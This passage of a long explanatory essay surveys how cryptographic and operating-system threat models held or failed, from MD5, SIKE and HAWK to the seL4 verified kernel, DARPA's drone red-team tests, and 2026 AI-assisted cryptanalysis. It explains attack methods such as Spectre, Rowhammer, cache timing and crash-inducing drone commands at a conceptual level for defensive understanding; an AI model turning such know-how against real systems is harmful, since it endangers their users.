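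In 2008 another team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and an MD5 collision to get a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2012, sixteen years after Dobbertin's warning, researchers discovered that the Flame spyware carried a Microsoft signature forged with an MD5 collision.

The NSA published a first version of SHA-1 in 1993 and replaced it two years later, adding a one-bit rotation without explaining why. The rotation made collisions harder to find. Researchers found one in the first version in 2004, but SHA-1 itself lasted until 2017, when a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced a collision. Users had twelve years' notice, because Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu had shown in 2005 that a collision should take about 2^69 operations instead of 2^80.

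SHA-2 is a more complicated relative of SHA-1, designed by the same agency, and after 2005 many cryptographers expected it to be broken next. NIST ran a competition from 2007 to 2012 to have a replacement ready, but the resulting hash, SHA-3, has not been needed as a replacement so far. In 2024 researchers found a collision for 31 of the 64 steps of SHA-256, the most common version of SHA-2, but nobody has published one for all 64.

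### Triple DES and ChaCha20

Triple DES addressed DES's short key by running DES three times with separate keys. The best general shortcut for breaking it still takes about 2^112 steps. Its weakness is that it encrypts only 64 bits at a time, so by the same arithmetic as for hash functions, two encrypted blocks will probably match after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes.

Triple DES is usually used in a mode where the sender XORs each message block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. If two encrypted blocks match, their inputs matched too, and an eavesdropper can calculate the XOR of the two message blocks from the encrypted blocks that came before them. In 2016, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used such matches to recover a website's login cookie from about 785 gigabytes of traffic. NIST responded by cutting the limit on data encrypted under one key to 8 megabytes,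 and stopped approving the cipher for encryption after 2023. Cryptographers had known for decades that matches become likely once one key encrypts enough data, and Triple DES held for anyone who stayed well under that amount. With AES, which has 128-bit blocks, matches don't become likely until about 300 billion gigabytes.

Daniel Bernstein's ChaCha20 uses only additions, XORs and rotations, so it has no table lookups for an attacker to time. The year it came out, cryptographers attacked seven of its twenty rounds with slightly less work than trying every key. Over the next fifteen years, they reduced the work that attack required and extended it by about half a round.

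The 2026 attacks by AI models fit the same pattern. Anthropic reported gains of less than tenfold against SHA-1 and against Salsa20, the cipher on which ChaCha20 is based. Claude Mythos Preview did far better against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher still has 11 more rounds than the attack covers.

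### Rainbow, SIKE and the post-quantum contest

Users of all the ciphers above must already share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key and keeps another private, so strangers can set up an encrypted connection or check a signature. Every such scheme needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo without the private key. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could undo the calculations that nearly everybody uses. NIST therefore asked for post-quantum schemes, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones, and in 2017 accepted 69 entries.

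By Bernstein's count in 2023, attackers had broken 48 percent of those 69 entries. They had also broken 25 percent of the 48 that were still unbroken when the first round ended. The 28 entries NIST took forward did no better, with 36 percent later broken. Breaks in this count ranged from total collapse to a smallest key size that turned out to be too weak. These are still very high failure rates for specialists' designs, and most of the broken entries fell within six years.

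Rainbow was one of three finalists for signatures. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations, and its private key is a hidden layered structure that makes them easy to solve. In February 2022, seventeen years after Rainbow was published, Ward Beullens showed how to use the layers to recover a private key for the smallest proposed version in a weekend on a laptop.

SIKE collapsed more suddenly. Its private key is a secret path from one elliptic curve to another. The public key gives the curve at the end of the path and where the path sends certain known points, which the two parties need to arrive at the same secret. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to another round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru announced that a theorem from 1997 lets an attacker use the extra points to check a guess at one step of the path before going on to the next, much as someone could work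 out a password if an error message confirmed it one letter at a time. They recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour. Larger keys didn't help, because the attack's running time hardly grows with key size.

SIKE's designers had published those extra points since 2011, and the theorem was even older. Researchers had studied the scheme publicly for eleven years without noticing the connection, probably because few people knew both subjects.

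### RSA and the forecasts of factoring

RSA has weakened more predictably. The public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. Mathematicians expected factoring to get easier, so users choose the size of N by forecasting how well attackers will be able to factor while the secret still matters.

The first forecasts were poor. In 1978 RSA's inventors recommended a 200-digit modulus and estimated that factoring it would take 3.8 billion years at a million steps a second. A German team factored a 200-digit number in 2005 with the equivalent of about 55 years of work on one processor. Faster processors account for a factor of a few thousand in the speedup, and better algorithms account for the rest.

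Later forecasters allowed for improving algorithms. In 2000 Richard Brent noticed that the cube root of the number of digits in the record had been rising along a straight line. Writing D for the digits and Y for the year, the line is

Y = 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6.

| Size of N | Year on Brent's line | Year someone publicly factored it |
|---|---|---|
| 663 bits (200 digits) | 2006 | 2005 |
| 768 bits | 2010 | 2009 |
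| 829 bits | 2012 | 2020 |
| 862 bits | 2013 | September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 2014 | September 2026 |
| 1024 bits | 2018 | not yet |

Brent's predicted dates were right to within about a year until 2009, then too early by eight years and later by more than twelve. Part of that lag may be only because people had stopped trying. Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit number on 3 September with the help of an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit number sixteen days later. The agents used otherwise idle machines and adapted existing free software to run on graphics processors, without needing a new algorithm.

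The people who set key sizes allowed a much larger safety margin than Brent's line required. In 1999 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul assumed that better hardware and better factoring methods would each double attackers' factoring power every eighteen months, and recommended keys of at least 1,881 bits for 2020. The public factoring record in 2020 was 829 bits. NIST stopped approving new signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013, and Weis now considers such keys vulnerable to many organizations with data centers full of graphics processors. By the standard formula for the best algorithm, breaking a 1024-bit key should take about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit key, and breaking a 2048-bit key, the most common size today, should take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit key.

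RSA's threat model has held against factoring on ordinary computers. Its users expected factoring to improve at a rate they could measure, and they moved to bigger keys before they had to. But a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would make any practical key size useless.

### HAWK

After choosing its first post-quantum standards, NIST asked for more signature schemes, and by May 2026 it had narrowed the candidates to nine. HAWK was the only one based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its designers set out to explore a completely new direction in lattice-based cryptography, according to Leiden University (2026), where one of them, Léo Ducas, is a professor.

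HAWK disguises the simplest grid, the points with whole-number coordinates. Either short perpendicular arrows or long slanting ones can describe this grid. The public key gives the lengths of the slanting arrows and the angles between them, and the private key lets its owner convert them back to the short ones. The owner signs a message by finding a grid point close to a target that depends on the message. This is easy with the short arrows and hard with the long ones, but anyone can check the distance.

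A flat square grid looks the same after its two axes are swapped. Only the points on the diagonal stay in place, and they form a one-dimensional grid inside the two-dimensional one. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, another of HAWK's designers, had proved that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of HAWK's disguised grid could recover the key by finding a short arrow in a grid of about half the dimension. That would take far less computation, because the difficulty grows exponentially with dimension. At the time, they didn't think the result affected HAWK, since nobody had found such a symmetry.

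Claude Mythos Preview found one in July 2026. This and the attack on seven-round AES were the month's two major results. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The person supervising knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on project management. Two copies of the model worked on the central idea. One rejected it as infeasible, while the other got it to work. After exchanging messages, both agreed that it worked.

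The Hacker News gives Anthropic's estimates for all three versions:

| Version | Work before | Work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic described this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, though by its own figures the exponents fell by between 28 and 41 percent. HAWK-512 was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST estimates would take about 2^143 operations, and the attack's 2^108 is far below that. The attack therefore broke HAWK's threat model, even though nobody could carry it out against the two real versions.

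The HAWK attack was also much easier to check than the AES attack. Anthropic released a program that recovers a HAWK-256 key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, then signs a message with the key to show that it works. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and published on 28 July. The next day the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition. They could have restored its strength by doubling the parameters, but HAWK's main attractions were its small size and speed, and it couldn't compete at twice the size.

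HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. The competition worked as intended, since HAWK failed before anyone depended on it. But the decisive step used known tools and cost about as much as a junior researcher's salary, which is less reassuring.

### The December 2026 statements

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even security experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was.

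The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. But he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, so using it is presumably expensive or difficult.

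On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a program won't remove them. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. On 6 December, Constantin (2026) also named no algorithms in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

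The advice to move to the post-quantum standards strongly suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key schemes. The main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, do the same jobs as RSA and elliptic curves. A browser that adopts ML-KEM still encrypts the page with AES or ChaCha20, so the move wouldn't fix a flaw in either cipher. The two companies also wrote that the new standards rely on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses.

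The NSA's call for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption doesn't prove that existing encryption has a further weakness, because the agency had been giving the same advice for years because of quantum computers. Its rules already required new purchases for national security networks to be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Nobody has publicly ruled out a further weakness, though.

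Cryptographers disagree about how much more the NSA's wording reveals. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones but still accepted RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that the popular 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that earlier NSA guidance already specified RSA and the larger curve, so the NSA would have made the same choices with or without a new attack.

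Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says he was briefed, gave a broader warning. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." The Financial Times, however, reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2048-bit keys. Valsorda's guess fits these reports best, but Hurst is right that we can't tell from the public wording whether it is correct.

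If Valsorda is right, the threat model for elliptic curves had almost no room for error. An elliptic-curve private key is a number k, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed point to itself k times. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published way to recover k on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps and uses a method from 1978. Decades of work had not improved on that method much, so designers assumed an attack would take 2^128 steps and left little margin for better mathematics. RSA's users had planned for better mathematics because attacks on RSA kept improving.

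The replacements rest on newer assumptions. On 30 November Anthropic published quantum algorithms for the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The labs and Whitehouse described this work as separate from the secret discovery. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms beat earlier ones only on lattices far larger than those in the standards, so they don't break anything in use. But they undermine the assumption that the extra structure that makes these schemes fast doesn't help attackers.

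One precaution is a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve so that an attacker has to break both. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* disputed a case for using ML-KEM alone. The NSA had long discouraged hybrids, but its December advice allows one. The designers of a hybrid don't have to predict which half will fail, though it is little help if both do.

### Are symmetric ciphers harder to undermine?

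The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July 2026, after the HAWK attack, that AI threatens public-key schemes more than symmetric ciphers, where both sides share one key. The designer of a symmetric cipher can combine any steps that are quick to apply and messy to untangle. A public-key designer needs a neat mathematical object with a secret way to reverse it. People have found only a handful of these, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks.

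MD5 and SHA-1 are a problem for this argument, because both are as messy as any cipher and both were broken. Their lack of a key partly explains why, but RC4 had a key and was broken too. RC4 once protected about half of encrypted web traffic. Its output was slightly uneven, which let researchers recover login cookies, and the internet's standards body banned it from web encryption in 2015. Less famous ciphers may be no better. The Hacker News reports that when researchers gave five AI models 191 codebreaking tasks, each model broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes.

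AES won a contest, while SIKE and HAWK were contestants, so comparing them is also unfair. Among schemes that people relied on for decades, RSA and elliptic curves had outlasted DES, RC4, MD5 and SHA-1 as of December 2026. This comparison uses only the public record, which may be incomplete. IBM's DES designers, for example, knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and kept it secret for twenty years.

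Green's argument is better at explaining how schemes fail. Attacks on symmetric designs usually advance a few rounds at a time, and users of MD5 and SHA-1 had eight and twelve years' warning. A single insight about SIKE's structure broke every key size. The effects of repairs differ too. AES's four spare rounds slow it only a little, but doubling HAWK's parameters would have sacrificed the small size and speed that were the reason to use it.

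## The seL4 kernel and the drones built on it

Encryption doesn't help once an attacker controls the computer that holds the key. The operating system is supposed to stop a hostile program from taking over the machine, but ordinary operating systems often fail to. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that programmers leave one to three bugs in every thousand lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, which implies thousands of bugs even if programmers have become much more careful. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an automated search of the Linux kernel by one of the company's AI models had found 948 flaws that let a program with limited rights gain more. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

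In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel's code matches its specification. By contrast, cipher designers can't prove that a cipher such as AES is secure. The team has since extended the seL4 proof, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, has hired professional hackers to attack aircraft that run the kernel.

### A small kernel that hands out capabilities

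The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it can read and change anything. Linux runs its file systems, network code and device drivers in the kernel, so a bug in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel contains only the code that can't work outside privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and network code run as ordinary programs alongside the applications, and the kernel isolates them all from one another.

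seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, about a thousandth of what a mainstream kernel has. It starts and stops threads, controls which memory each program can reach, carries messages between programs, passes on signals from devices and shares out processor time. Smallness alone doesn't make a kernel safe. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems that also use microkernels.

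To access a piece of memory or another program, a program on seL4 must hold a capability, a token that combines a reference to one object with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores the tokens, so programs can't forge them. A program with only the right to send on a channel can't receive on it. A program can pass on a copy of a capability with the same rights or fewer, and take the copy back later. If an attacker takes over a camera program that holds capabilities for the camera, its own memory and one outgoing channel, the attacker gets access to only those three things.

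Most operating systems keep a list of who may use each file, and a program acts with all of its permissions at once. In 1988 Norm Hardy described how this can go wrong. A compiler had permission to write to the directory that held a company's billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. On seL4 the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the billing file instead of its name, and wouldn't have one.

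seL4's designers treated memory the same way. When a program asks for a new thread, it has to supply the memory in which the kernel will keep the thread's records. A hostile program that asks for a million threads therefore uses up its own memory and nobody else's.

### From specification to binary

The central proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what the specification allows. The specification describes what each request to the kernel does to the state of the system, without the details of how. Write a for a state in the specification, c for a state of the running C program, and R(a, c) for the statement that the two match. The team proved that

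if R(a, c) holds and the C code can move from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

So if the two match when the kernel starts, they match after every step that follows.

It's easier to see why such a proof covers every input with a toy example. Suppose a program asks the kernel for entry number i in a table of n entries, and the kernel runs this line:

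`if (i < n) return table[i]; else return ERROR;`

A tester might try a few million values of the index i, but if i is a 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the table size n can vary too. A proof needs only two cases to cover every i and n. If i is less than n, the entry exists and the kernel returns it. Otherwise, the kernel returns an error without accessing the table.

The real proof treats each request to seL4 in this way, for any arguments and any valid starting state. A hostile program can run ordinary instructions on its own memory and make requests to the kernel in any order. Each request leaves the kernel in another valid state, so any sequence of requests does too. Any new attack technique will still consist of instructions and requests. This makes seL4's threat model a capability bound, though it is only a coincidence that seL4's tokens are also called capabilities.

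Functional correctness rules out whole classes of bugs in the verified code. The kernel can't write past the end of an array, follow an invalid pointer or crash.

The team began the proof by stating hundreds of theorems and marking each unproved one with the word "sorry". According to seL4's *History*, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009. By then it had spent 11 person-years and written 200,000 lines of proof about some 8,500 lines of C. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, count another two person-years for designing and writing the kernel and nine for improving the proof tools. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

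Heiser reports that the proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If a specification grew in step with the code, a kernel a thousand times larger would take a million times the work, or 11 million person-years. Developers could reduce this a lot by proving modules separately, but the quadratic growth is still a good reason to keep the kernel small. At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argued that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to use.

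The 2009 proof covered seL4's C code and assumed that the compiler would correctly translate it into the binary instructions that processors run. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably has bugs. C is also ambiguous in places, so GCC might interpret a line differently from the people who wrote the proof. Researchers therefore built a tool that proves that the finished binary behaves as the C code should. They have to repeat the check for every new binary, but they no longer have to trust the compiler on the processors that the tool supports.

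### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure. If the specification let every program read every other program's memory, the 2009 proof would still have succeeded. So the team also proved that the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality. Because the code matches the specification, these results apply to the code too.

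The security proofs for seL4 all start from a policy, which lists the components of a system and what each may do to the others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a result called authority confinement, which means that no component will ever gain more authority than the policy gives it, whatever the components do. Integrity means that a component can change only what the policy allows. If component A may only send messages to component B, for example, the most A can change outside itself is B's message buffer and the record of whether B is waiting. Availability means that A can't interfere with B's access to its own resources.

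Confidentiality is harder to prove, because an attacker can learn a secret without reading it directly. The property researchers proved for seL4 is a version of noninterference, which means that if the policy gives information no route from B to A, then A must see exactly the same things in two runs that differ only in B's data. The seL4 version also handles indirect routes. If the policy lets a camera send data to a mission program and the mission program send data to a radio, the camera's data can reach the radio only through the mission program.

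NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the team worked, announced the confidentiality proof for 8,830 lines of C, but the proof had heavy restrictions. Devices couldn't access memory directly or interrupt the processor, and the proof didn't cover timing. System builders also had to set a schedule when they compiled the kernel, fixing how much processor time each group of programs would get for as long as the system ran. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the proof work, finished a verified change that lets a system switch between several such schedules, so it can give its programs long turns while they start up and shorter ones afterwards.

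A proof for one type of processor doesn't automatically carry over to another. The original proof applied to 32-bit Arm chips. Proofcraft didn't complete the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which most phones use, until 21 August 2026. This was difficult partly because some data on these chips can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches from one program to another, and the team had to show that the next program can't learn anything from it.

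### Assumptions and unfinished proofs

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where a fault could still occur. The table adds the main configurations and properties that nobody had fully verified by late 2026.

| Outside the proofs | What could go wrong | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code | a mistake on entering or leaving the kernel | manual review |
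| About 1,200 lines of boot code | the kernel starts in an unsafe state | manual review |
| Hardware | a faulty or damaged chip behaves differently from the model | assumption |
| Devices with direct memory access | a device overwrites the kernel | verified drivers or protective hardware needed |
| Several processor cores | two cores interfere with each other inside the kernel | proof under way for a separate kernel on each core |
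| Mixed-criticality version | an error in the code that rations processor time | functional correctness proof finished for RISC-V chips, Arm next |
| Timing | one program learns another's secrets from delays | proof under way |

A careful reviewer can check 340 lines of assembly, but the assumption that the hardware works correctly is harder to check. Attackers can also make it false, and in such cases, Heiser says, "all bets are off." In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. The program can thus change memory it has no right to change without breaking any rule that the kernel enforces.

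The proof's restriction to one core matters because nearly every modern processor has several. seL4 can run on all of them, but the proof then no longer applies. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are therefore working toward a separate copy of the kernel on each core. This is also faster because it avoids the locks that a shared kernel needs to stop cores from interfering with each other. Those locks can add around 50 percent to the time critical operations take.

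The mixed-criticality version of seL4 is for machines that run vital and less vital tasks on the same processor. A control loop might need 20 milliseconds of work in every 100, while a network driver needs frequent short turns in between. This version can limit the driver to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can't use more than a fifth of the processor's time. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, on 29 June 2026.

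Programmers learn how the kernel behaves from its English reference manual. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that nobody has proved that the formal specification satisfies everything in that manual. The proof is especially difficult for a request that waits for another program. A program waiting for a signal may sleep through thousands of unrelated events, and the proof has to show that none of them disturbs what the program was relying on. Sison's group has nearly finished such proofs for a few requests.

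### Spectre and the missing clock

The toy example also shows the consequence of leaving out timing. To save time, a modern processor predicts which branch of an `if` will run and starts executing it before the comparison is finished. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results.

An attacker can exploit this with the Spectre technique, which researchers disclosed in January 2018. The attacker first makes many requests with a valid i, so that the processor predicts the check will pass. The next request has an i far beyond the end of the table, but the processor still starts reading `table[i]`, which is now a secret byte elsewhere in memory. If later code uses this byte to choose a position in another table, the processor may read that position too. Then the comparison finishes, the processor discards the work, and the attacker gets an error message.

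The functional correctness proof still holds. The kernel correctly returned an error, and no secret reached a register or a variable. But the discarded read left a line of memory in the cache. The attacker can time reads of the 256 possible positions, as in the cache attacks on AES, and the one fast read reveals the byte.

NICTA had written in 2013 that the confidentiality proof "doesn't cover timing channels", so calling this a bypass isn't just an excuse after the fact. seL4's team didn't predict Spectre, but it had disclosed where users had no protection. That disclosure is little comfort to someone whose secrets leak, and a user who heard only that seL4 had a proof of confidentiality could easily have expected more protection.

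Two cooperating programs can also communicate through timing. Suppose one program has access to a secret but no permission to send messages, and a spy program runs next on the same core. The first program can fill the cache with its own data or leave it alone, and the spy can tell which by timing its own work. Repeating this sends the secret one bit at a time.

In 2019 Qian Ge, Heiser and two colleagues proposed a defense called time protection. For every piece of hardware that can carry such a trace, the kernel must either divide the hardware between programs or reset it before the next program runs. The position of data in a large cache depends on its physical address, so the kernel can divide the cache by giving programs addresses that map to different parts of it. Caches and branch predictors inside each core are too small for this, so the kernel has to clear them. Clearing can take longer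 after a busy program than after an idle one. If it takes between 5 and 20 microseconds, for instance, the kernel has to wait the full 20 every time, or the next program could infer from the delay what the last one did.

The kernel needs help from the hardware to do all this. Ge's tests on x86 and Arm processors showed that they had no instruction for clearing some of this state, so the kernel couldn't close certain leaks. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a RISC-V design that provides the missing support. One instruction clears everything inside the core and then waits until a set time, and the large cache has adjustable partitions that the kernel can clear separately.

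The proof that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware isn't finished. Work on it kept breaking the kernel's existing proofs, but Sison told the September summit that a new approach had removed the main cause. For now, people who run seL4 on ordinary Intel or Arm chips have no proof that it prevents timing leaks, and probably no complete defense against them.

### The Little Bird tests

A proof can't show that its own assumptions are true, so it helps to have skilled people attack the finished system. DARPA arranged such attacks in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. The program's two aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter that any researcher could work on and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

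Fisher and colleagues, who ran the program at various times, write that the attackers in its threat model knew everything about the design, including the source code, but had no physical access to the aircraft. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one person could use them against many vehicles at once. The builders assumed that the hardware worked and that the encryption was strong. They also left out radio jamming, since nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting.

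DARPA began by giving a red team six weeks with the original aircraft. The team could take control of the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and crash the operator's computer. They attacked the Little Bird in 2013. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory faults in third-party components, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

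The Little Bird has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground and handles the camera. The original mission software was a single Linux program of 87,000 lines, so a flaw in the camera code could expose everything else. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They put the whole Linux system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security, but it made the later stages possible.
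2. They split the software into several virtual machines and gave each one only the channels it needed.
3. They rewrote the mission control, communication and encryption parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, using a language called Ivory that rules out memory errors.
4. They left the camera software in its Linux virtual machine and treated it as hostile.

Commands from the ground could then reach the flight computer only through a component that checked their encryption. If attackers took over the camera software, they could at most send false data to the mission program, which checked what it received.

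A system like this contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistake among them could create a vulnerability. The engineers therefore used a tool to set them up. They described the components and their connections, and the tool generated the capabilities and a proof that they matched the description.

| Test | What the attackers started with | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
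| Original aircraft | documents and source code | six weeks | control of both |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, phase 1 | the same, radio only | six weeks | no way in |
| Both rebuilt aircraft, phase 2 | the same, plus full control of Linux on board | six weeks | camera software lost, flying unaffected |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | hostile camera software and an infected USB stick | one flight | some subsystems lost, flying unaffected |

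In phase 2, DARPA gave the attackers administrator rights inside the Linux virtual machine, so they could run any code they wanted there. A few thousand lines of verified C separated that code from the flight controls. The attackers destroyed the quadcopter's camera application in mid-air, but the aircraft kept flying. In the 2017 test, the safety pilot aboard the Little Bird never had to touch the controls.

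The original aircraft provide a comparison that most security claims lack. Attackers with the same access and six weeks to work succeeded before the rebuild and failed after it. But the engineers changed many things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to seL4. The phase 1 quadcopter didn't use seL4. It resisted attack because it was built with Ivory, ran a different small operating system and authenticated commands properly. The best evidence for seL4 itself comes from phase 2, in which the attackers were already on the machine and the kernel's isolation kept them from the rest of it.

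On 6 August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, and invited people to hack into it, but nobody succeeded. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, announced that the kernel had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". Heiser didn't say in the announcement how many people tried, how long they had or what the rules were, so it adds only a little to the HACMS results.

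### Were the tests too easy?

Six weeks is short compared with the more than 25 years that cryptographers have spent on AES or the 37 years that the Venona codebreakers worked. One agency paid for both the defense and the attack, and nearly everything published about the results comes from people who ran the program or built the aircraft. The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, calls the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" rather than all. The claim that the team found no exploitable vulnerabilities also applies only to the parts that the engineers had rebuilt. The Little Bird's flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no comparable proof. The engineers accepted this because the flight computer could reach the outside world only through the mission computer.

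The red team's access partly makes up for the short time. On the first day it had the source code, the design documents and a way into the camera software. Real attackers would need months to get the code and documents, if they could get them at all, and more time to break into the camera software. The proof already covered bugs in the verified code, so the tests were for finding mistakes in the assumptions and in the connections between parts. Six weeks is a more reasonable amount of time for that than for showing that the code has no bugs.

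seL4's code and proofs have been public since July 2014. Attackers now have better reasons to target the kernel, because the Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in production cars since 2024 and it also runs in national security systems. But failed attacks on these products don't get published, so years of use without a reported breach are weaker evidence of security than a single documented test.

The threat model's exclusions are a bigger limitation than the six weeks. A jammer can cut a drone off from its operator without touching any software. The engineers couldn't prevent that, so they specified what the aircraft should do when it loses contact. The model also excluded attackers with physical access to the hardware, which is a serious omission for a drone that may come down in enemy territory.

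To decide what security the aircraft needed, Cofer and colleagues also went through public catalogs of known attacks and common weaknesses. They then tried to rule out each kind of weakness instead of blocking particular examples. For instance, they proved that the phase 1 quadcopter was memory safe, which defeats every attack that depends on a memory error. But neither a catalog nor a proof can supply a requirement that nobody has thought of.

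### Harmful commands in the right format

The rebuilt quadcopter rejects any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and obeys all others. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, argue that this protection does not cover attackers who have taken over the ground station or who work there. Such an attacker can send valid commands that destroy the aircraft.

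Their examples come from MAVLink, a widely used drone-control language with more than 300 commands. One command opens the parachute. The documentation for ArduPilot, a popular autopilot, warns against doing this while the drone is climbing, but the software doesn't check. Another command changes the limit on how fast a drone may tilt. The PX4 autopilot sets the limit at 220 degrees a second and accepts anything up to 1,800. When two other settings are high, raising the limit to 221 is enough to crash the drone, even though all three values are within their official ranges.

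Cofer and colleagues had left out such attacks on purpose. They thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft, since an operator might have good reasons to crash one. They also acknowledged having no straightforward answer to an attacker who steals an authorized user's identity. Under their threat model, a harmful command from a stolen account counts as a bypass, but it can still crash the aircraft onto people below.

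In the last phase of HACMS, engineers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a set area. seL4 protects the monitor from tampering. The geofence limits where a hijacked aircraft can go, but it wouldn't stop someone from opening the parachute at the wrong moment.

Amorim and colleagues propose a more general monitor, which checks every command against rules before the autopilot receives it. An attacker who controlled the drone's network software could bypass earlier monitors of this kind. In the new design, seL4 isolates the network software from the monitor and the autopilot, so every command has to pass the check. The team has tried this in simulation with PX4 and ArduPilot.

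The kernel can guarantee that the monitor sees every command, but somebody still has to write the monitor's rules. The parachute rules were easy to write because ArduPilot's documentation lists four conditions for opening it safely. Nobody has such a list for every combination of 200 adjustable settings. The defenders still have to anticipate what could go wrong, but considering only commands is a much smaller task than considering every bug in the software.

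### No public AI attack yet

As of early December 2026, nobody had published an attempt to break seL4 with an AI system. The gap is notable because AI models now find many flaws in other software. Besides OpenAI's search of Linux, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of its findings and confirmed about 91 percent as real vulnerabilities.

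An AI model would have a much harder time finding exploitable bugs in seL4's verified C than in the boot code, the assembly, the unverified multicore version or the drivers that run on top of the kernel. An exploitable bug in the verified C would mean that an assumption was false, the specification allowed something harmful, or the proof tools had made a mistake.

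## Where bugs were found in verified software

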